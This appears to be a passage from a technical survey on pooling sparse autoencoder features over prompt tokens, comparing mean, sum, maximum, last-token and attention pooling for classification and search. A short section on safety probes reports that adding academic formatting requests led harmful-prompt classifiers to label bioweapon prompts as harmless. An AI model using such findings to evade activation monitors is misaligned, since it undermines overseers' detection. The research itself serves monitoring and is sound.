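| Last token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A might respond to French text and feature B to a particular name, so the prompts would be very different. But neither the mean nor the sum distinguishes the two features at either length. The maximum does, though it would be the same if B fired at strength 8 on every token.

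The simplest remedy is to report how often a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, does this across samples instead of tokens. At each chosen position, it records a feature's mean activation and its density, the percentage of samples in which the feature is active. Dividing the mean activation by the density gives the feature's average strength when it fires.

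Merging how often a feature fires with how strongly it fires is harmless when measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) assembled ten-sentence paragraphs in which zero to ten sentences concerned an environmental, social or governance topic. They scored the paragraphs with linear probes on raw activations. With mean pooling, the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 across twelve combinations of model and topic. It was 0.61 to 0.89 with whichever pooling rule had classified single sentences best, usually the last token or the maximum. The same arithmetic applies to SAE codes as to raw activations, since a linear score of an average is the average of the scores.

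Repetition gets in the way when we only want to know whether something occurs. For this reason, *MaxSketch* (2026), a method for counting distinct objects in a stream of data, uses maxima. Once an object has contributed a large value, further copies of it keep raising a sum but leave the maximum unchanged.

A persistent signal can also disappear before any pooling. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAEs for single tokens apply their threshold before averaging. If a feature's threshold is 4.2, a reading of 4.1 at every token gives a mean of zero, while a reading of 4.3 at every token gives a mean of 4.3.

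### Dilution and the loss of sparsity

If a feature fires on only one of a prompt's T tokens, with strength a, its mean over the prompt is a/T. At strength 10, that is 0.5 in a question of 20 tokens and 0.005 in a report of 2,000 tokens. A feature that fires on every token of the report at strength 0.1 has a mean twenty times as high. So when a long, polite message contains one threatening sentence, the mean of the matching feature can be close to zero even if the feature responds strongly to that sentence.

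Averaging can also dilute features within a single word, because tokenizers often split a word into several pieces. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) represents each word by the code of its first piece, on the grounds that averaging over all the pieces could dilute the features that carry the word's grammatical category.

Dilution can be an advantage. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares a text to a signal that varies from token to token. Averaging smooths away details that change quickly and keeps what persists across many positions, such as a topic or a manner of speaking. But Wang and colleagues point out that averaging preserves surface detail as well as semantic content. This follows from the product formula. A feature for commas or bullet points may fire often enough to keep a high mean, while a feature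 for the most important word in the text may have a low mean because the word occurs only once.

Averaging also lengthens the list of active features, because a feature has a nonzero mean if it fired anywhere in the prompt. With 60 active features per token, a 200-token prompt has 12,000 firings. If all 16,384 features in the dictionary were equally common and fired independently, about 8,500 of them would fire at least once. Real prompts activate fewer because some features are much more common than others and related tokens share features, but the list is still too long for someone to read in full.

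Most of the entries are small, so researchers often discard some. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. One keeps only the strongest 20 or 50 features at each token before adding up the codes. The other adds up all the codes and then replaces each total with 1 if it is above 1 and with 0 otherwise. The second method makes the vector simpler, but whether a feature passes the cutoff depends partly on the length of the text. A feature with an average strength of 0.02 stays below the cutoff in a text of 40 tokens and passes it in a text of 60.

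### Order and co-occurrence

Shuffling the T codes leaves their mean unchanged, so the mean feature vector does not record where in the prompt a feature fired or which of two features fired first. The same is true of the sum, the maximum and the firing rate.

Shuffling the words in a prompt changes the codes themselves, because each activation already reflects the tokens before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for topics related to coffee was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). If the sentence began with "Africa" and mentioned coffee only later, the activation at "Africa" could not reflect the coffee. Two prompts with the same words in a different order will therefore usually have different means.

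How much information about word order survives averaging depends on whether the dictionary has features that respond to it. Another feature that Ronge and colleagues tested was labelled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee. It fired on tokens after "cup of", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. The strength of such a feature depends partly on word order, and the mean preserves its total over the prompt.

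The mean also omits which features were active on the same token. Suppose features P and Q both fire at strength 1 on the first token of a two-token prompt, and neither fires on the second. In another two-token prompt, P fires at strength 1 on only the first token and Q at strength 1 on only the second. Each feature has a mean of 0.5 in both prompts. In a restaurant review, this can hide whether the customer liked the food or the service. "The food was excellent but the service was terrible" and "the service was excellent but the food was terrible" could produce the same averages for food, service, praise and complaint. The two reviews' averages would differ only if some features responded to combinations, such as praise for food.

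A table of how often each pair of features fires together would restore this information, but 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. A more compact option is to split the prompt into meaningful parts and pool each part separately. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematics problems with solutions. They compute a mean and a maximum for the problem and another pair for the solution, then concatenate the four vectors. The maxima are meant to capture localized patterns that the means would dilute.

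### Markers, templates and system prompts

The averages so far weight every token equally. A prompt also contains tokens that aren't part of the written text, and their codes can dominate the mean.

The marker at the start of the text is the most extreme case. Ronge and colleagues found features in Llama-3.1-8B with strengths between 100 and 245 on this marker, which can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary text. One of them, labeled "monetary values and financial information", had a strength of 156. Even if it fired on no other token, its mean would be 7.8 in a prompt of 20 tokens and 0.78 in a prompt of 200, so comparing short prompts with long ones would suggest that the short ones are about money.

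Leaving the marker out of the average removes this error. It also removes most of the features that Delisle and Tan linked to massive activations in this model, because those features fired almost exclusively on the marker. The average should exclude the end-of-text marker too, because Lieberum and colleagues also left it out of Gemma Scope's training data.

For chat models, the software also wraps each turn in a template, with tokens that indicate who is speaking and where the turn ends. *Breaking the Block* (2025) measured which features respond most to these tokens. In one SAE for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a single feature had an average strength of 7.1 on the marker that opens a turn's header, while the next strongest feature on that marker had 0.8. A prompt with one question contains this marker at least twice, before the question and before the reply. In a 20-token prompt, two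 such markers alone would give the feature a mean of about 0.7.

Discarding template tokens is not always right, however, because the model may gather information there that it needs for its reply. *Many Are My Names* treats the five tokens between turns in Google's Gemma as a separate group, citing evidence that the newline just before the reply predicts the emotion the model goes on to express. This newline is also the last token of the prompt, so the last-token rule would select it. Averages meant to describe the user's wording should exclude these positions, but pooling them separately may help in studying the model's state before it answers.

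A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, causes a different problem. If it has S tokens and the user's message has U tokens, the mean over both is

$$\bar{z} = \frac{S\,\bar{z}_{\text{system}} + U\,\bar{z}_{\text{user}}}{S + U}.$$

The system prompt comes first, so its feature activations are the same whatever the user writes. If it has 300 tokens and the user's message has 30, it makes up 91% of the average. Suppose two such messages share no features with each other or with the system prompt, and the mean vectors of the two messages and the system prompt all have the same length. The overall means of the two prompts would still have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Averaging only over the user's tokens avoids this, although their activations still reflect the system prompt through attention.

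Padding is a purely technical matter. To process several texts at once, the software fills the shorter ones up to a common length with meaningless tokens. All these exclusions fit into one formula. Let $w_t$ be 1 for tokens that should count and 0 for the rest:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,z_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The mask has to be applied to the denominator too, so that the sum is divided by the number of real tokens. Delisle and Tan, for example, cut texts at 128 tokens and pad shorter ones on the right. If a 20-token text is padded to 128 tokens, dividing by 128 instead of 20 makes every entry 6.4 times too small. The last-token rule also has to be applied to the last real token, since the last row of a shorter text is padding.

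### Unequal lengths

Even with perfect masks, prompts of different lengths are hard to compare. The sum of a feature's activations grows with the number of tokens, and the maximum tends to grow too, because a longer prompt has more tokens on which the feature could fire strongly. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens independently, the probability that it fires at least once is about 10% in a prompt of 10 tokens and over 99% in a prompt of 500.

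The mean does not grow in this way, but it is noisier for short texts. If this feature has strength 10 whenever it fires, its expected mean is 0.1 at any length. The standard deviation is about 0.03 for texts of 1,000 tokens and about 0.3 for texts of 10 tokens. Roughly 90% of the 10-token texts will have a mean of zero, and the rest will have a mean of at least 1. When a collection is sorted by the mean of a rare feature, short texts will therefore cluster at both ends of the list, even if the feature is equally common in all the texts.

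Dividing by T also does not make two prompts comparable if one contains extra text. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how adding a reminder to be neutral about correlations to a prompt changes a model's features. The reminder makes the prompt longer, so the researchers repeated their analysis using mean codes instead of summed codes. In a task about belief in conspiracies, features for analytical frameworks and causal reasoning increased in all three models, and features for details of the scenario decreased.

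Dilution alone would lower the means of the features for the scenario's details, because the reminder adds tokens that are not about the scenario. The features for analysis could rise because they respond to the reminder's own words. Using sums, which extra tokens cannot dilute, gave consistent overall conclusions, so dilution is probably not the whole explanation. But a sum also includes the reminder's own features. A cleaner test would pool only the tokens shared by both prompts. If the reminder came after these tokens, their codes would be identical in the two prompts, since a token cannot attend to later ones. If it came before them, any difference in their codes would be an effect of the reminder on how the model processes the scenario.

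For unrelated texts, researchers usually match lengths. They can cut all texts to the same number of tokens, split long ones into equal chunks, or compare texts only with others of similar length. Cutting discards the end of longer texts, while splitting keeps it but produces several vectors per text. Researchers can also give the classifier the length as an additional input. Jing and colleagues add 26 simple measurements to their 960 pooled feature values, including length statistics and the share of digits. A classifier can then correct for length, but it can also use length as a shortcut, so researchers should compare its accuracy with that of a classifier given only the length.

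### Rescaling

Pooled values can differ by orders of magnitude, and the largest ones dominate any distance between two vectors. Taking logarithms reduces their influence. Values of 0.1 and 50 differ by a factor of 500, but ln(1 + z) maps them to 0.095 and 3.93, which differ by a factor of about 41.

The result depends on whether the rescaling comes before or after the averaging. In the four-token example, features A and B both have a mean of 2, so taking the logarithm after averaging gives ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for both. Taking it at each token first gives A an average of 1.10 and B an average of (ln 9)/4 ≈ 0.55. Rescaling first separates the two features because steady firing then gets a higher average than a single strong burst with the same mean. However, the linearity identity no longer holds, since decoding an average of logarithms does not return the average reconstruction. With a maximum instead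 of an average, the order makes no difference, because the largest value remains the largest after taking logarithms.

Document search has a longer tradition of such corrections. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, treat features as if they were words and rank documents with BM25, a standard formula from keyword search. They add up the codes and take the square root of each total, because a feature's strength is not a count of occurrences. For a feature with a resulting value f, the formula computes

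$$\frac{f\,(k_1 + 1)}{f + k_1 K}, \qquad K = 1 - b + b\,\frac{\text{document length}}{\text{average length}}.$$

The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, f values of 1, 2 and 10 give scores of 1, 1.38 and 1.96, and the score cannot exceed 2.2. The constant b controls the correction for length. At b = 0 the formula makes no correction, as with a plain sum, and at b = 1 it uses f relative to the document's length, as with a mean. Values in between suit collections in which longer documents partly repeat themselves and partly add new content.

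BM25 also multiplies each score by a weight for rarity. If n of N documents contain the feature, the weight is

$$\log \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}.$$

A feature that occurs in 10 of 1,000 documents gets a weight of about 4.5, and one that occurs in half of them gets zero. This weighting discounts features that are common across documents, which masks and length corrections do not do. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that fired on 96.67% of all tokens. A reader would have to compare a prompt with other texts to learn that this rate is normal for the feature.

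## How mean, sum, maximum and last-token vectors compare in classification and retrieval

Researchers can test a pooling rule by training a probe on the pooled vectors and measuring how well it classifies new texts. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conclusions depend heavily on the baseline, because pooled SAE codes can look good next to badly pooled raw activations.

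### Maximum pooling in an early classifier study

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) trained probes on synthetic prompts to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on other synthetic prompts and on prompts written by people. Probes on each feature's maximum over the prompt matched or slightly beat probes on raw activations pooled the same way, but only on the synthetic prompts. On the human-written prompts, last-token vectors did better. The paper presents the work as preliminary.

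Overfitting may explain the difference. The maximum gives the probe about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does, so the probe has more chances to pick up quirks of the synthetic data. Bricken and colleagues found one such quirk, a feature for academic formatting instructions that counted as evidence of harmlessness. When they added requests like "Aim for 2000 words, with research quotes/links" to 300 harmful prompts, the probes classified almost all of them as harmless. Probes on raw activations had the same weakness.

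SAE features had a clear advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the feature probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. However, the SAE's training data included extra biology text, so an SAE trained on general text might not do as well.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes much more broadly, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The tasks include identifying headlines that made the front page and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each task, they took the SAE code of the last token, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

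They tested whether SAE probes help a researcher who already has other good classifiers. They started with five kinds of classifier on the last token's raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the activation to its main directions, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. This "quiver of arrows" test prevents a researcher from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

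With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, since readable features might help most when data is poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare, and neither change gave SAE probes an average advantage. When they flipped up to half the labels, an SAE probe did no better than plain logistic regression. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) improved only marginally on earlier SAEs on the same 113 datasets, though it gained more on another benchmark.

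Kantamneni and colleagues tested maximum pooling, which takes each SAE feature's highest value over the whole prompt, on 60 randomly chosen datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With maximum pooling, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines included a probe that could use every token's raw activations. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 2.2%, so the differences probably come from a handful of datasets.

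### Pooling raw activations fairly

Bricken and colleagues had pooled raw activations by taking the maximum of each coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, and a small example shows why. Suppose a concept has the direction (0.6, −0.8), and a text has three tokens with activations

$$(4,\,0), \qquad (0,\,2), \qquad (3,\,-4).$$

The third activation is the concept's direction at strength 5. The maximum of each coordinate is (4, 2) with or without the third token, so the pooled vector doesn't show that the concept was present. An SAE feature with this direction has readings of 2.4, −1.6 and 5 on the three tokens. Its maximum is 5 with the third token and 2.4 without it. If the feature's threshold is 3, the maximum without the third token is 0.

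Since the residual stream has no privileged basis, a concept can lower a coordinate as easily as raise it. Taking each coordinate's maximum across tokens mixes values from different tokens into a vector that may resemble none of the activations. Averaging avoids this problem because rotating the activations rotates their mean in the same way.

The stronger baseline is the attention-pooled probe. It learns two vectors of d numbers, q and v, and computes

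$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

The product of x with v measures the evidence at a token, and the product with q determines how much that token counts. The weights a are positive and add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have evidence of 1, −1 and 4, and their products with q are 0, 0 and 3. The third token then gets 91% of the weight and the score is 3.6, compared with 1.3 for a plain average.

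Several simpler pooling rules are special cases. If q is zero, every token has weight 1/T and the probe scores the mean activation. If q is a large multiple of v, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the most evidence, so the score is close to the maximum over tokens. If every prompt ends with the same template token, training can set q to select that token. The probe therefore learns from the training data how to weight tokens, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a pooling rule in advance. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that pooling of this kind might improve probes on both features and raw activations.

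### When a feature fails on new text

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on texts that differed from the training data. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

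Pooling cannot fix this, because a feature that is zero at every token has a mean, sum and maximum of zero. The result also contrasts with that of Bricken and colleagues, who succeeded on translated prompts. A probe that combines many features may include some that respond in several languages, while a probe that relies on one feature misses whatever that feature misses.

Last-token vectors can also depend too much on how a text ends. In a task of distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human text, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The generated texts ended in a period more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space. In an average over 200 tokens, the final period would have had a weight of only 0.5%. Probes on raw activations learned the same shortcut, so the cause is the dataset and the choice of token, not the SAE.

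### More favorable results for SAE features

Gallifant and colleagues, who add up the codes and turn each total into 0 or 1, report better results. Their classifiers for harmful prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, toxic language and similar tasks reached macro F1 scores above 0.8. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. Their baselines were a probe on the last token's raw activation and a classifier on word counts weighted by rarity. Because the SAE classifier used every token and the raw-activation probe used only the last, any advantage over that probe may come from the pooling rather than the features.

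The advantage of summed features over raw activations was also sometimes small. In classifying toxic language across several languages, summed features scored 0.794 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, and raw activations scored 0.792. In an earlier layer, raw activations scored higher, at 0.772 compared with 0.759. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried converting features to zeros and ones and found no significant benefit.

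In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes on GPT-4o at OpenAI for detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Their SAE had about half a million features. Maximum pooling greatly improved the SAE probes but made probes on raw activations worse, as the three-token example suggests. SAE probes with maximum pooling generally beat probes on the last token's raw activation, except on sentiment.

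The strongest alternative to the SAE probe added a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probed the activation at the last token. This method needed the fewest labeled examples, and with many examples it performed about as well as the SAE probe. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, while maximum pooling collects it from the tokens where it appears. They did not test an attention-pooled probe. Much like the "living room" feature, SAE probes trained on English generalized poorly to other languages compared with last-token probes on raw activations.

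| Study | Pooling of SAE codes | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum; last token | Raw activations with the same pooling |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token; maximum | Five classifiers on the last token; attention-pooled probe |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Sum, with or without conversion to 0 or 1 | Last token; weighted word counts |
| Tillman and Mossing | Maximum; last token | Last token, with and without an added question; maximum of raw coordinates; the model's own answer |

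The studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. SAE codes pooled over all tokens often beat a single raw activation, but the advantage shrinks when the method using raw activations can combine all tokens just as flexibly. *GateWatch* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, reports that earlier work found no consistent advantage for SAE probes and that their accuracy depends on the layer, the SAE's size and the pooling rule.

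### Matching the rule to the target

A simple model shows why no pooling rule is always best. Suppose a probe gives each of a text's 100 tokens a score. In texts without the target, the scores are independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A target can then show up in different ways:

- A brief event, such as a single threat, raises one token's score by 6.
- A pervasive style, such as formal language, raises every token's score by 0.5.
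- A conclusion that the model reaches only at the end, such as whether an answer is true, raises the last token's score by 3.

If the target raises the scores of r of a text's T tokens by a, the mean rises by ra/T. The noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so this rise equals ra/√T standard deviations. The maximum of 100 noise values averages about 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so a target affects the maximum only if it raises some token's score to around 2.5. The table shows how much each target raises the pooled score, measured in standard deviations of that score across texts without the target.

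| Target | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief event | 0.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Pervasive style | 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Conclusion at the end | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3 |

The sum gives the same values as the mean when all texts have the same length. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the mean's value for the brief event falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and its value for the pervasive style rises from 5 to 16. Real scores differ from this model because neighboring tokens have related scores, so averaging removes less noise, and because attention can carry information about an early event to the last token.

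An SAE's threshold also affects the comparison because it sets most of the noise to zero. If a feature fires only on threats, even a tiny mean shows that the text contains one, and a probe can compensate with a large weight, though that weight is harder to learn. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns networks that detect hallucinations, proves that averaging weakens the training signal for a feature by the square of the share of tokens on which it is active. For a feature active on 2 of 200 tokens, the squared gradient, which measures how strongly training adjusts the weights, is about 10,000 times smaller with the mean than with the maximum. Rescaling the features before training should remove much of this difference.

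The maximum is also good for telling texts apart, because it keeps the features for rare words. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, max-pooled features were the best at identifying a text among ten candidates, but not the best at describing it.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared pooling rules on raw activations from three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used last-token activations to compute one direction that separates true from false answers and another that separates positive from negative reviews. At the last token, these directions had AUCs of 0.957 to 0.983. Applying the same directions to every token and keeping the highest score lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and task.

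Part of the reason may be that each additional token is another chance for an accidentally high score. Activations in the middle of a text also differ systematically from those at its end, so a direction that separates the classes at the end may not separate them elsewhere. Sadeghi and Becker's result shows that a last-token probe can't simply be reused to scan a text. It doesn't show that maximum pooling fails with a probe trained for it, because they did not compute directions from all token positions.

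For mean pooling, they recomputed the directions from averaged activations. The AUC fell by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and rose by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that averaging does not hurt sentiment classification because sentiment is spread over the whole review. The truth of an answer, by contrast, may become clear only once the answer is complete.

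Results on sentiment partly disagree. Tillman and Mossing also found that the maximum did worse than the last token on movie reviews, but they found that averaging raw activations, after scaling each to the same length, did substantially worse than the last token too. The studies used different models, texts and scaling, any of which could explain the disagreement. The best rule can also differ between closely related tasks. When Hazenoot and colleagues classified single sentences, the last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

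### Document search

In document search, a word that comes up repeatedly is usually more informative about a document than one mentioned in passing, which favors the sum. Clavié and colleagues, who rank documents by applying the keyword formula BM25 to SAE features, found that summing each feature's activations across tokens worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum. They attribute the difference to weaker, repeated activations, which taking the maximum discards.

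It makes sense that the difference is small, because their method dampens repetition after summing. Suppose a feature fires with strength 4 on one token of one document and on each of four tokens of another, and both documents have average length. The maximum is 4 in both, while the sums are 4 and 16. The method takes the square roots of the sums, which are 2 and 4. BM25 with k₁ = 1.2 turns these into scores of 1.38 and 1.69, so four times as many firings raise the score by only 23%.

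The summed features performed competitively with the search models they came from. Clavié and colleagues measured this with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Across 15 datasets, their method raised the average for Contriever, an older model that represents each text as one vector, from 0.415 to 0.474. The average for Nomic, a stronger single-vector model, rose only from 0.521 to 0.526. The average for GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token and compares the tokens directly, fell from 0.547 to 0.500. Pooled features can therefore improve on a single vector but can still lose information that comparing all tokens would use.

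The best rule may also differ between features. *CASPER* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search engine for scientific papers that describes each text by word tokens and by 30,000 phrases such as "transfer learning". It takes the maximum for word tokens, because one strong match can show that a word matters. It takes the sum for phrases, because a research concept that matters to a paper tends to come up throughout. Training with the maximum for both lowered average nDCG@10 on eight benchmarks from 0.368 to 0.357.

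These phrases are not SAE features, and the model learned its weights with the pooling rule in place, so the result applies to SAE features only by analogy. But SAE dictionaries contain a similar mixture. Clavié and colleagues classified about a third of their features as responding to particular words and most of the rest as broad topics. They summed all of them, so it is still unknown whether a mixed rule would improve SAE-based search.

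### Direct tests of averaged codes

Most of these results concern the maximum, the sum or the last token, and few studies have tested the mean of SAE codes directly. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports one of the broader tests, covering 35 classification tasks on profession, sentiment, product category, language, programming language and topic. Mean pooling did slightly better than maximum pooling. The test conditions favored the mean, because most of the classified properties persist throughout a text and the texts had at most 128 tokens, which limits how much averaging dilutes a feature.

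*Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to choose examples for training a model to follow instructions. The trained model scored 2.24% on the benchmark AlpacaEval when the examples were chosen by last-token codes and 1.96% when they were chosen by mean codes. On a second set of benchmarks, the scores were 31.50% and 31.46%, respectively. Differences this small in a single comparison are weak evidence that either method is better.

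Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, come closest to a full comparison. They pooled both SAE codes and raw activations by the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted average, and also trained attention probes. But they used only two tasks, detecting spam and detecting dishonest answers, and wanted to know how few positive examples a probe needs. Their main results average over the five best probes, so readers can't use them to rank the pooling rules.

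Kantamneni and colleagues pooled SAE codes across the 113 datasets only by the last token and the maximum. None of these studies compares mean SAE codes with mean raw activations and attention-pooled probes on a collection that broad. The mean raw activation would be an especially informative baseline, because the mean code determines it up to the average reconstruction error and also records which features were active. No study has tested at that scale whether this extra information improves predictions on new texts or mainly gives the probe more ways to overfit, or how dilution affects mean codes in documents of thousands of tokens.

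## Averaging the activations first, and autoencoders trained on averages

Every SAE result above comes from encoding each token and then pooling the codes. A researcher can also average a prompt's activations and encode the average once. The resulting code has about as many active features as a single token's code, so a person can read the whole list even for a long document. But this code differs from the mean feature vector, and an SAE trained on single tokens reconstructs averages poorly. Several groups have therefore trained SAEs on averages, or changed the training in other ways to favor features that describe more than one token.

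### Why the order matters

For each feature, the encoder computes a reading and then applies the activation rule. A feature's reading on the average activation equals the average of its readings on the individual tokens, so it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the reading. But the activation rule is not linear, so averaging before it can give a different result from averaging after it.

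Suppose a feature has readings of 3 and −3 on a prompt's two tokens. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, so the mean code is 1.5. The reading on the average activation is 0, so the code of the average is 0. More generally, let P be the average of the readings with negative ones set to zero, and let N be the average size of the negative readings, with positive ones set to zero. Then

$$\text{mean of codes} = P, \qquad \text{code of mean} = \max(P - N,\, 0),$$

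and the difference between them is the smaller of P and N. With ReLU, the two orders agree only if a feature's readings never have opposite signs.

This matters most for features that fire rarely. If a feature has a reading of 10 on one token of a 200-token prompt and −0.2 on the rest, P is 0.05 and N is 0.199. The code of the mean is then zero, while the mean code is 0.05, which is small but still shows that the feature fired.

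With a threshold, as in JumpReLU, the code of the mean can also be larger than the mean of the codes. The second and third rows below use a threshold of 1.

| Readings on two tokens | Activation rule | Mean of codes | Code of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | ReLU | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 1.3 | JumpReLU | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| 0 and 1.8 | JumpReLU | 0.9 | 0 |

In the second row, the feature is present at a similar level on both tokens, but encoding first discards the 0.9 because it is just below the threshold. In the third, the feature is present on only one token, and averaging first pulls it below the threshold. Compared with encoding first, averaging first therefore favors weak, steady signals over short, strong ones. With TopK, whether a feature is kept also depends on the strength of the other features. A feature that ranks among the k strongest on only a few tokens can drop out of the top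 k after averaging, replaced by one that is moderately strong throughout.

### Token-level SAEs on averaged inputs

An averaged vector can also be so unlike the SAE's training data that its code means little. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives an extreme example using a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Mayne and colleagues built one for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They took 340 pairs of prompts, one with an answer showing the behavior and one without, subtracted the second activation from the first in each pair, and averaged the differences.

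When they encoded this vector with a Gemma Scope SAE, the two strongest features had strengths of 95.0 and 36.3. The same two features were also the strongest for a vector of zeros, at 89.1 and 35.9, so the code mostly reflected the SAE's offsets.

The cause is a component that the model's activations share regardless of the text. Activations are normally very negative along the strongest feature's direction, and the SAE learned an offset of 86.2 to cancel this. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, so the offset has nothing to cancel. Stretching the resulting vector to a normal length does not restore the component.

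An SAE also cannot give a feature a negative strength. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without the behavior. Their strengths in the steering vector should be negative, but the SAE sets them to zero. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two prompts separately and then subtracting their feature strengths. This allows negative values and gives the SAE only ordinary activations as input, but each difference then includes two reconstruction errors.

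A plain average of activations is less extreme because it keeps the shared component, but it is still unusual enough that a token-level SAE reconstructs it less accurately than single tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson measured the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the input, so an output of all zeros would score 1. Their token-level SAE had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages.

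### SAEs trained on whole turns

Der and colleagues instead trained an SAE on averages from the start. They ran conversations between people and chatbots through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged the activations over each turn. They kept the SAE design the same, with 32,768 features and about 128 active per input. Averaging reduced the data from 266 million tokens to about 1.6 million turns, with roughly 170 tokens per turn. For a turn of that length, a token-level SAE produces more than 21,000 feature firings, while a turn-averaged SAE produces about 128.

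They expect averaging to change which features the SAE learns. Much of a token's activation is information specific to that token, such as its place in the sentence and what might come next, and many token-level features detect particular words or syntax. Averaging acts as a low-pass filter that removes most of this detail, so an SAE trained on the result can use its limited number of active features for what persists across tokens, such as topic or tone.

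The turn-averaged SAE had an error of 0.097 on averages, about a quarter of the token-level SAE's. It cannot describe single tokens; its error on them is 1.799, which is worse than returning zeros. Der and colleagues tried two designs that handle both averages and single tokens.

The decoupled design splits each activation $x_t$ into the turn's average, $\bar{x}$, and the token's deviation from it, $x_t - \bar{x}$, and trains a separate SAE on each part. But changing a turn-level feature shifts every activation in the turn by the same amount, so the deviations and the token-level features stay the same. This makes it impossible to trace influence from one set of features to the other.

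The nested design uses one SAE, much like a Matryoshka SAE. The first h features must reconstruct the turn's average on their own, and all the features together must reconstruct each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert \hat{x}(x_t) - x_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \hat{x}_{1:h}(\bar{x}) - \bar{x} \rVert^2.$$

With α = 1 and half the features in the first group, it did almost as well on each kind of input as the SAE trained for that kind.

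| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

Only errors in the same column are comparable. Averages vary less than single activations, so an SAE's constant offset alone accounts for more of an average than of a single activation.

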